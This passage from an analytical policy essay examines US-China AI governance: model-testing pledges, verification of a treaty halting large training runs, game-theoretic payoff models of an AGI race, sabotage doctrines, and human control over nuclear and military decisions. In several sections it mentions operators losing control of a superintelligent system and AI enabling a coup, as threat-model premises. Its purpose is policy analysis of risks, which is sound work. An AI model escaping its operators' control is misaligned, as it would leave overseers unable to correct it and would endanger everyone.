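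The American government's actions in 2026 are a closer example of a state limiting AI for its own reasons. On 12 June Washington restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, the version with safeguards, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from public use. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the government later lifted the restriction on Fable but kept Mythos for approved American users. OpenAI also staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request before releasing it broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Washington was therefore willing to delay American products, but the delays only affected who could use finished models and didn't require American companies to stop developing better ones.

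### Why promise what one would do anyway?

A promise to test AI models seems to add nothing if the state would test them anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander nearly concede this when they discuss the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They write that each government had its own reasons for the policy, and that the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it.

Sheehan answers that talks provide information. A government that knows nothing about its rival's precautions will assume there are none, which strengthens the case for racing. He does not expect American officials to believe China when it says it takes a risk "very seriously". But a detailed discussion can show whether Chinese experts have thought hard about the risk, which helps Washington predict what China will do. As Sheehan accepts, a state can understand a danger and still neglect it, so such a discussion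 provides weaker evidence than an inspection.

The two sides can also learn from each other's methods, making testing cheaper or more effective. Some methods would also help a rival build stronger models. Sheehan would still share a technique that made an adversary's model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, but would withhold techniques with a worse balance between safety and capability.

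Common standards offer each country assurance that the other's models are safe, which neither can get alone. Without it, MacCarthy expects each country to shut out the other's models. He reports an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Under his proposal, a neutral body would set standards, authorised auditors would test models against them, and websites that distribute models would have to check for a certificate. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, likewise argues that assessments must work across borders because AI services do.

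American testers could fairly easily catch cheating on such a standard if the Chinese model were open, since they could download it and repeat the tests. They would have more trouble with a closed model, because the developer could show the auditors one version and sell another.

A shared pledge may also help a leader at home. American companies can oppose a testing requirement by arguing that it would hand the lead to China. That argument is weaker if Beijing has publicly accepted the same requirement, even without proof that it complies. The Straits Times reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so a shared pledge could make it easier for him to add them.

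Presenting the pledge as a concession is risky, however. If China tests its models only to gain access to American chips, it has a reason to stop testing if it loses that access. Sheehan also doubts that a government making half-hearted concessions would solve a difficult technical problem.

### When a model fails its test

A test causes little delay if the model passes or needs only a quick repair. A serious failure can take months to fix, and nobody knows in advance how many. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that pacing means giving a laboratory "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) relays her view and adds that market pressure will influence how long companies wait. A government that promised to wait until a model was safe would accept a delay with no fixed limit.

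Suppose a failure raises *k* to 2 and *m* to 5, while *a* stays at 4. A state that complies while its rival defects is now 3 points worse off than if it had defected too. If both countries would still rather both wait than both defect, the pledge has become a prisoner's dilemma.

A failed test should change *a* too, because it shows that the model is more dangerous than its developers hoped. If withholding the model would prevent more than 7 points of harm at home, the state should still wait, whatever its rival does. The decision is harder when a model may be dangerous, because the government has to weigh an uncertain harm against a visible loss of ground to its rival.

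That loss depends partly on what the government holds back. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public but shared it with selected organisations, which used it to find weaknesses in their own systems. A state could keep a failed model off the market while its own agencies used it and its companies trained the next one. It would lose sales and some economic benefits, but much less strategic ground. If fixing the model required halting training, a two-month delay would use up a quarter of the eight-month lead McGuire estimates the United States has. The same delay in China would put it ten months behind.

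Failing the test for some abilities may make a model more attractive to a government. Werbach expects neither country to give up AI that can find unknown software flaws for cyberattacks, because their armed forces and intelligence services value it. A government might therefore honor a pledge to test for this ability and keep the model from criminals, while using the model for its own purposes.

Anthropic, too, thinks acting alone is no longer enough when delays are longer. It distinguishes one company's decisions to put safety before speed from an industry-wide effort to prevent a race to the bottom. It says the industry-wide effort requires verifiable coordination between government and industry.

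## The case that mutual restraint on AI training can hold

A country that stops training its best models gives up more than one that only tests them, and a rival that keeps training gains the difference. The case for a halt therefore depends on the United States and China each wanting to keep the agreement as long as it can tell that the other is doing so. Supporters believe that both would, which would make a halt an assurance game in the payoff tables.

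In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) direct this argument at people who want the United States to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks) before China does. These people assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and argue that, if they are true, racing is a bad choice even for the country that wins.

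### How a race endangers the racer

To give a decisive advantage, a superintelligence would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so Beijing would see an American project near completion as a threat to its survival. It might attack American data centres and chip factories in the hope of keeping the war limited. China might not attack if it failed to grasp what was at stake, but the argument for racing assumes that it does. The United States could also avoid an attack by keeping the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a project of the necessary size. China might also hold back because it expected to win the race, but then an American victory would be far from certain.

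The system would also threaten its owner, because one that could defeat China's armed forces could probably defeat America's too if its operators lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that rivals would keep pace with gradual progress, so only a very rapid jump in ability could give one country a decisive lead. In theory, operators are also most likely to lose control during such a jump, and a race presses them to finish before they have adequate safeguards.

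Even an AI system that obeyed its operators could end American democracy. The company, project leader or security officials who controlled it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. This is a good reply to Americans who want to race to defend democracy. It would be less persuasive to a leader who expected to hold that power himself, and it gives Beijing no comparable reason to stop racing.

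Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would rather not build superintelligence if it believed the other would not. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their example, a state gets 10 points if both cooperate, 2 if it alone defects, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is greater than one in nine. This explains why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

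Another example in the paper implies a much stricter requirement. In it, the United States is about to finish a superintelligence and is 90 percent sure it can control the system. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end in Chinese dominance or in loss of control. If the United States regards those outcomes as equally bad, building carries a 10 percent chance of the worst result and stopping carries a 20 percent chance, so it builds. By the same reasoning, it would stop only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build.

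The two examples differ because they assume different dangers from building. In the second, the confidence a state needs is 100 percent minus the risk it runs by building. If the chance of war or a coup raised that risk from 10 to 40 percent, 60 percent confidence would be enough. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. A mild preference does make restraint stable once both sides trust each other, but each would need to be almost certain of the other.

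### What a halt would require

An inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may also expose its military secrets, and the state may prefer an arms race to that. Katzke and Futerman take this point from Coe and Vaynman, who studied why arms control is so rare. They think it rules out arms control for AI in general, because offices and armies use much the same systems. They are more hopeful about an agreement on superintelligence, because training it would require the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. A country could also run its military AI in other buildings, so inspectors of the training sites would learn little about it.

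Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty along these lines. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations in a run:

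| Operations in one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

People could keep using existing models. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips there. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of the monitoring.

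Sixteen H100s at full speed would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could not quickly break the ban. However, 1,600 hidden chips could do it in about a week, and would cost roughly $50 million at the same price. The coalition would therefore have to find the chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues would use sales records, electricity consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and spies to find them. They would not rely on voluntary declarations, because they expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips.

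Counting chips is not enough if researchers keep finding ways to use them better. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, within five years a training run too small to require monitoring could produce a model as capable as one trained at the ban's threshold today. They therefore also propose banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and inspectors could interview them.

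The research ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify. A small research team doesn't need a building that a satellite could spot, and its discoveries would make every chip its government held more valuable. A state that kept the ban while its rival broke it could fall behind even if inspectors accounted for every chip.

A council on which the United States and China each hold a veto would run the agreement. It would approve "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites and would need consensus to act. Unless the inspection rules make an exception, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. To guard against this, the draft relies mainly on each country continuing to watch the other with its own satellites and intelligence services.

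Because the chips would survive, a country that left the agreement could restart training quickly. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to preserve the economic benefits of current AI. Keeping the chips also gives a complying state some protection if its rival leaves openly, since the complying state could restart quickly too.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign. They estimate that if the United States halted without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

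### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, presents a simple model in which either side of this dispute could be right. In the model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one country arrives first. A pledge in this model is a promise to keep to the baseline pace, which is milder than a promise to halt.

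The payoffs depend on four quantities:

- A, the value of arriving first
- B, the value of arriving second
- x, the chance that a country at the baseline pace arrives first when its rival accelerates, which is below one half
- c, the cost that both countries bear if either one accelerates

The shared cost c covers misuse of AGI, loss of control over it, and conflict between great powers. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of arriving first. This gives the following payoffs for one country:

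| | Rival keeps baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps baseline pace | R = 0.5A + 0.5B | S = xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| State accelerates | T = (1 − x)A + xB − c | P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

A state that accelerates alone raises its chance of arriving first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and pays c. It gains by doing so when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than the left side, it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

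They do not calculate exposure, but it follows from their table:

P − S = (0.5A + 0.5B − c) − (xA + (1 − x)B − c) = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If the rival accelerates, both countries bear the shared cost c whatever the complying state does, so c doesn't affect how much that state loses by complying. A more dangerous race makes the rival less tempted to cheat, but if the rival cheats anyway, the complying state loses just as much by having kept its word.

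Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The table below compares a shared cost of 10 with one of 20:

| | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| T | 66 | 56 |
| R | 60 | 60 |
| P | 50 | 40 |
| S | 34 | 24 |
| Exposure (P − S) | 16 | 16 |
| Betrayal loss (R − S) | 26 | 36 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

If the shared cost doubles, the rival no longer gains by cheating a complying state. Betrayal loss rises by 10, but exposure stays at 16.

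The confidence formula also becomes simpler. Since R − T equals c minus exposure, the denominator (P − S) + (R − T) is just c. The state should comply when the probability p that its rival complies satisfies

p > (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

This is 16/20, or 80 percent, when c is 20, and falls to 40 percent when c is 40. Within this model, then, Katzke and Futerman are right that greater danger reduces the need for reliable verification.

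Exposure in this model is always positive, because x is below one half and A is larger than B. A state therefore never gains by keeping the pledge when its rival breaks it. This result depends on the assumption that one reckless country causes as much danger as two, which Abraham and colleagues say could be changed. They also studied a version with repeated decisions, in which restraint becomes easier if cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime.

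### How likely disaster has to be

The quantity c combines the probability of a catastrophe with its severity. To separate them, suppose that the country that wins the race gains 1 point, the other loses 1, and each loses 9 in a catastrophe. If neither builds superintelligence, each gets 0. Let d be the probability that building it ends in catastrophe.

If winning is worth 1, a catastrophe −9 and mutual restraint 0, a state that builds alone with probability d of catastrophe can expect (1 − d) − 9d, or 1 − 10d. That is worse than mutual restraint once d exceeds 10 percent. More generally, if a catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse once d exceeds 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 50 percent if k is 1 and 1 percent if k is 99.

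Below the crossover, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it an assurance game. But a state just above the crossover still needs to be almost certain of its rival. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so winning and losing cancel out and P is −9d. If the state alone refrains, it gets −(1 − d) − 9d. Its exposure is therefore 1 − d, and the confidence it needs is (1 − d)/9d:

| Chance that building ends in catastrophe | Confidence needed in the rival |
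|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 25% | 33% |

Scher and colleagues report that in 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. With these payoffs, someone who put the danger at 10 percent would need to be certain that China would comply, while someone who put it at 25 percent could accept a one-in-three chance. Halving the estimate of danger can therefore affect the decision more than extensive inspection. The factor of nine is also a guess, and a government that thought losing the race was nearly as bad as a catastrophe would choose a much lower factor.

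### If the loser can catch up

Abraham and colleagues assume a fixed prize for the winner, but the prize is smaller if the other country builds its own AGI soon afterwards, because arriving second is then nearly as good as arriving first. Suppose this raises B, the value of arriving second, from 20 to 70, while A, the value of arriving first, stays at 100, x at 0.3 and c at 10. A complying state's exposure then falls from 16 to 6. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which a state needs to be 60 percent confident that its rival will comply, even though the race is no more dangerous.

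President Trump appears to hold the opposite view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Taken literally, this claim puts B close to zero. With B at zero, exposure is 20, and even a shared cost of 20 would make a state comply only if it were certain that its rival would too.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead large enough to justify a race would also make the race extremely dangerous. A sceptic could reply that a lead might be very valuable without being decisive, and that building the system quickly might be only slightly dangerous. A would then be well above B and c would be small, making the game a prisoner's dilemma. To rule this out, Katzke and Futerman would need evidence that the prize and the danger grow together. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent but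 note that a link could change what countries choose.

### The leader and the follower

Most of these calculations give both countries the same payoffs, although the United States is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this difference. Each country either races or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. Racing raises a country's chance of winning, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance that humanity loses control of the resulting AI, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues give a safe win a value of 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

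Their formulas show how bad a catastrophe must be before each country prefers to pause. The table applies them to a race in which the winner takes everything and the better-placed country is quite likely to win:

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Cost above which the follower pauses if the leader does | Cost above which the leader pauses even if the follower races |
|---|---|---|
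| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 70% | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 1.0 |

As the lead grows, the leader becomes readier to pause alone and the follower less willing to pause at all. If the leader has a 90 percent chance and a catastrophe costs 2, the payoffs are:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| T (races alone) | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| R (both pause) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| P (both race) | 0.47 | −0.22 |
| S (pauses alone) | 0.57 | −0.27 |
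| Exposure (P − S) | −0.10 | 0.05 |

In a situation that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader should pause even if it knows that the follower is cheating. The leader's chance of winning falls from 90 to 67 percent, but any victory will be safe. The follower is in a prisoner's dilemma. Its chance of winning is only 10 percent if both pause, but rises to 33 percent if it races alone.

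In this model, a wider American lead gives China more reason to cheat, whereas McGuire expects it to make China more willing to accept limits and keep them. He could still be right, because he relies on better detection and the threat of retaliation, which the model leaves out. But they would have to outweigh China's stronger temptation to cheat.

Reducing the loss from defeat works better in the model. If the losing country could count on 40 percent of the value of a safe win instead of nothing, and a catastrophe still counted as a loss of 2, the follower would narrowly prefer to pause alongside the leader. An American promise to share the benefits of AI, if China believed it, might therefore do more for Chinese compliance than a longer lead.

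The leader's negative exposure also depends on what Roussel and colleagues mean by a pause. In their model, one country eventually wins even if both pause, and a leader that pauses alone still wins two times out of three. This kind of pause is closer to a promise to develop AI carefully than to a promise to stop. If the United States shut down its training for a year while China continued, the US chance of winning might fall much further, and its exposure could become positive.

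### Sabotage as another option

Besides complying or defecting, either country might damage the other's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to keep the peace this way, and call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If the threat worked, a complying state would have less to fear, since it could stop a secret training run once it found one.

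*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* questions whether the threat is credible, arguing that neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. A cheated state would also have to find the right data centre in time, and carrying out the threat might start the war that Katzke and Futerman fear.

Sabotage could also become each side's normal policy. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China as players that can sabotage each other. In the model, cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. The rivalry gets worse when the model allows for powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation can appear when it includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the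 spread of dangerous AI.

Root's model agrees with that of Abraham and colleagues on the main point, that rivals who would otherwise compete can cooperate only if the danger is large enough. Neither model establishes that it is. Root's result also raises doubts about treating sabotage as an easy substitute for an agreement, because the threat of sabotage, which is meant to protect restraint, could prevent it.

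### When the payoffs are unknown

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same prize and the same danger, and that each knows this. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead.

If Washington puts the shared cost in the earlier example at 20 and Beijing puts it at 10, the United States is in an assurance game and China is in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors who found China in full compliance one day would therefore learn little about whether it would comply once it could hide a violation.

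Researchers often assume the answers to such questions. *GT-HarmBench (2026)*, a benchmark that uses game theory to study AI safety risks, classifies races for more capable technology as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In its example about autonomous weapons, a defence minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival holds back. The chosen payoffs make the example a prisoner's dilemma, but a minister who was more afraid of losing control of the weapons could be playing a different game.

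Roussel and colleagues offer some evidence that fear of AI is growing. They cite open letters from leading researchers, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments created from 2023 onwards. But the decision-makers' payoffs are the ones that matter, and Trump still opposed such controls at the Shenzhen summit. Rendall and colleagues believe China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race could push China into racing too.

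Uncertainty about the rival's payoffs also limits how confident a state can be that its rival will comply. Suppose American officials think there is a 70 percent chance that China fears the race enough to prefer mutual restraint. If China does not, it will cheat whenever it can avoid detection. Without inspections, American confidence in Chinese compliance cannot exceed 70 percent, less than the 80 percent required when c is 20. Inspections can close the gap if they would expose a violation early enough to make cheating unattractive even to a government that wants to win the race.

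Inspectors could also reveal too much about each country's progress. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early formal model of the AI race in 2016. As Roussel and colleagues summarise it, countries that know too much about a rival's progress may cut back on safety, which makes disaster more likely. A government that learned it was only slightly behind might be tempted to speed up to take the lead. It would be safer for inspectors to confirm that no training run had exceeded the limit without reporting how capable each country's models were.

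## Human control of nuclear launch and other military decisions

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has moved towards a halt in AI training, but in 2024 the countries' presidents agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. By the American account, the countries' presidents extended this principle to major military operations in 2026.

### What the presidents agreed

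President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The same words appear in the English account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024).

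In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said the two countries had never made this statement before. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, and presented the statement as a basic principle to build on. A reporter said China had recently declined to sign a document in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether Beijing's position had changed. Sullivan replied that he could not speak for China's decision-making. He also had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement.

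The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries may still let AI search radar data for incoming missiles, judge whether an attack is real and recommend a response. The pledge doesn't define human control or provide for inspections.

The 2026 understanding is much less definite. Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes three versions from the interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The widest reading requires a person to take part whenever a machine picks a target, while the narrowest requires only that a person order the operation and lets machines do the rest.

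None of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA, so they don't settle which reading is right. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026). The next day he announced "joint guardrails" on AI, again without details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

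The official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting is *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a Xinhua report whose title means "Xi Jinping meets US President Trump". It includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. In this account, the two sides agree to an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision covered | Use of nuclear weapons | Major military operations, or possibly every military decision AI makes |
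| American source | Written White House account | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese account | Same wording | AI in general must stay under human control |

Official accounts often leave things out, so Beijing's silence doesn't prove Bessent wrong. But there was a similar gap in 2024, when the White House reported that the presidents also stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner" and the Chinese ministry's account omitted this. Beijing may be more willing to publish a promise about nuclear weapons than one about the rest of its armed forces.

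### What a state gains by automating nuclear launch

If China secretly connected its missiles to a computer that could fire them without a human order, this would hardly help it launch a surprise attack. An attacker chooses when to strike, so it has plenty of time for a person to give the order.

Automation is more useful for retaliation, because a machine can respond within minutes or after an attack has killed the country's leaders. An enemy that is sure it will face retaliation is less likely to attack. But the enemy has to know about the automatic system, so a state that hides it loses most of its deterrent value.

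The United States would lose little by keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch. Its missile submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and they can fire hours or days after an attack. China would have to expect retaliation from them whether a person or a machine gave the order.

A simple formula compares the benefit of automation with its main danger. Let *g* be the amount by which automating its own launches lowers a state's yearly risk of suffering a deliberate nuclear attack. Let *e* be the yearly chance that its automatic system starts a nuclear war by mistake, and *D* the damage from such a war. If both kinds of war are equally bad, then

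P − S = (*g* − *e*)*D*

The danger from the rival's automatic system does not count toward exposure, because the complying state faces it whether or not it complies. Exposure is positive only if automation prevents more wars than it starts. The size of *D* affects how much is at stake but not which choice is better.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly risk of a deliberate attack is 1 in 1,000. If the state's submarines already make retaliation almost certain, automation might remove only a twentieth of that risk, so *g* is 1 in 20,000. An automatic system would then be worth having only if it started a war by mistake less than once in 20,000 years, and nobody could establish that by testing.

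Real warning systems have performed far worse. In November 1979 a training program made American screens show a large Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook reflected sunlight for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. An automatic system could require stronger evidence than these alarms provided, such as nuclear explosions on the country's own territory. That would lower *e*, but waiting for the evidence would lose some of the system's advantage in speed.

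A state's gain from automating when its rival does not, T − R, is also (*g* − *e*)*D*. So if mistakes are the larger danger, the state has no reason to automate out of fear or in the hope of an advantage. The nuclear pledge is then worth keeping whatever the rival does, and the state is not tempted to cheat as it would be in Chicken.

### The Soviet system called Perimeter

The Soviet Union built something close to the imagined violation. Its Perimeter system, which went on duty in 1985, was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. In the usual account, leaders would activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and communications with the high command failed, launch authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders directly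 to the nuclear missiles, with no action needed from the missile crews.

Perimeter counts as semi-automatic because of the officers. David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners also considered and rejected a version with no humans in it. No agreement with Washington required them to reject it, so their decision suggests that they saw an unsupervised machine as a danger to themselves.

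To pass on orders after a strike, the United States kept a command post in the air at all times from 1961 to 1990, with a general aboard who could take over. Britain still relies on a letter that each prime minister writes by hand, kept in a safe on every missile submarine. If Britain is destroyed, the submarine's commander opens the letter and reads what to do. Both methods deal with the death of the leadership without giving the decision to a machine.

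Perimeter became widely known in the West only in 1993, when Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, described it in the *New York Times*. For about eight years, the United States kept humans in charge while knowing little about its rival's system. There is little sign that it lost anything by this. Its submarines could still have retaliated. Perimeter greatly weakened any hope of disabling the Soviet Union by killing its leaders, but an American copy would not have restored that hope.

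The case is limited as evidence because no war tested either arrangement and the two countries had exchanged no promise on the subject. It is also unclear whether China would break the 2024 pledge if it built a system like Perimeter today. China could argue that humans control the decision because leaders activate the system and officers fire it. The United States could reply that a few junior officers, cut off from their government and following a signal from sensors, are not exercising the kind of control it meant.

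Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, later argued that it had made the world safer because a leader who received an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. If Yarynich was right, some automation can reduce the pressure to launch hastily. However, the leader could wait because retaliation was guaranteed, and submarines can provide much the same guarantee.

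### Promises made without waiting for a rival

In 2022, before China had promised anything similar, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. They did so jointly in a paper for that year's review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain's defence AI strategy and the Biden administration's review of nuclear policy also included the commitment. The American version was broader than the one Xi later accepted, because it required a human "in the loop" for actions critical to *informing* a president's decision as well as to carrying it out.

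Russia had made no matching promise, and in 2011 the commander of its missile forces had said publicly that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. The three governments committed themselves knowing that a nuclear rival might keep a semi-automatic system. Governments rarely give a more direct sign that they consider S at least as high as P.

The promises are good evidence that a state gives up little by making this pledge, but weak evidence that the pledge restrains anyone. All three governments could have been describing what they meant to do anyway, and no outsider can check that they do it. A later government can also change the policy. Russia has not joined since, and when Putin met Trump and Xi in November 2026, the three leaders agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, KJZZ reports.

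### Very short warning times

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the American and Russian heartlands, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take ten or fifteen minutes. Officers need part of that time to detect and assess the attack, which can leave a president only a few minutes to decide. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that faster and stealthier weapons might leave too little time for any human decision. They suggested that the United States might need an automated system of its own, based on AI.

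The argument for automation is strongest for missiles in fixed silos, which a state may lose if it doesn't fire them before the enemy's warheads arrive. Submarines at sea don't have this deadline. A state worried about its silos can put more of its weapons on submarines or mobile launchers, and can decide in advance who takes over if its leaders die. These measures give people more time to decide, whereas an automated system would still have to act on the same few minutes of uncertain evidence.

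China has more reason to worry about this than the United States does. Outside estimates in 2025 put its stockpile at about 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 for the United States, and it has fewer missile submarines. A Chinese planner might fear that an American strike could destroy most of China's force before anyone in Beijing gave an order, so *g* is probably larger for China. But that threat comes from the number and accuracy of American missiles, which would be just as dangerous if an American president ordered the launch. Secretly automating the American launch decision would therefore add little to the threat.

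The reply to the warning-time argument holds only if a state's nuclear forces can survive a first strike. If a rival's AI could find its submarines and mobile missiles, the state might again have to fire quickly or lose its deterrent.

### Why a battle is different

A ship's radar may detect a low-flying supersonic missile only half a minute before it hits. Since around 1980, navies have therefore used guns that can track and fire at incoming missiles by themselves. If the Shenzhen understanding covered every military decision a machine makes, both countries would have to change how their ships defend themselves.

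Human delay can also cost a side an engagement between groups of drones. Suppose winning an engagement is worth 100 points and losing it 0. With equal decision speeds, each side wins half the time. A side that lets its machines fire without approval also loses 5 points on average through their errors, such as attacks on its own troops or on civilians. The results depend heavily on how much the delay matters:

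| | Waiting for a human cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 35% | Waiting for a human cuts it from 50% to 48% |
|---|---|---|
| T (automates alone) | 60 | 47 |
| R (both keep humans) | 50 | 50 |
| P (both automate) | 45 | 45 |
| S (keeps humans alone) | 35 | 48 |
| Exposure (P − S) | 10 | −3 |

The pledge is a prisoner's dilemma in the left-hand column, while in the right-hand column each side does better by keeping humans in charge whatever the other does. The nuclear case resembles the right-hand column, with a much larger penalty for errors. Many battlefield decisions are probably closer to the left-hand column, but the numbers are invented, and nobody has published reliable figures for a war between two forces with modern AI.

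A state can easily prepare a hidden breach. A drone that needs an operator's approval to fire looks exactly like one that doesn't, and the difference may be a software setting that the owner can change on the first day of a war. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or how much human participation would be enough. A violation of the nuclear pledge may be just as invisible, as Perimeter was, but it matters less to a state that loses nothing by complying.

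A complying state can protect itself by building and testing the automatic mode but leaving it switched off. If it discovered in combat that its rival was using an automatic mode, it could then switch on its own. It would be exposed only until that discovery, unless the first battle decided the war. But the rival may mistake these preparations for cheating.

Both countries are already preparing to use AI more in their armed forces. Seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American armed forces' use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its enemies. Neither effort necessarily violates the understanding, since a person could still order each operation.

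A state may also stop complying without deciding to cheat. Liao warns that if nobody defines which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on AI recommendations. An officer who approves a target every few seconds takes part in the decision but has little control over it. Domestic law could set a clearer standard. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American armed forces, but Congress has not passed either.

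### Is nuclear launch a class of one?

McGuire called nuclear weapons "a class of one" because he thought neither country would give up the military advantages of AI anywhere else. The agreement Bessent described six months later is poor evidence against this view, although it seems to contradict it. The agreement is unwritten and has no definitions, and neither country has yet given anything up.

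The claim has another weakness. The 2024 pledge does not keep AI out of nuclear forces either, because both countries can use it for warning and planning. What they reserved for humans was one decision, in which a short delay costs little and a mistake could be catastrophic. Other military decisions may have the same features:

| Decision | What waiting for a human costs | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|
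| To use nuclear weapons | Little, if enough forces survive an attack | Negative |
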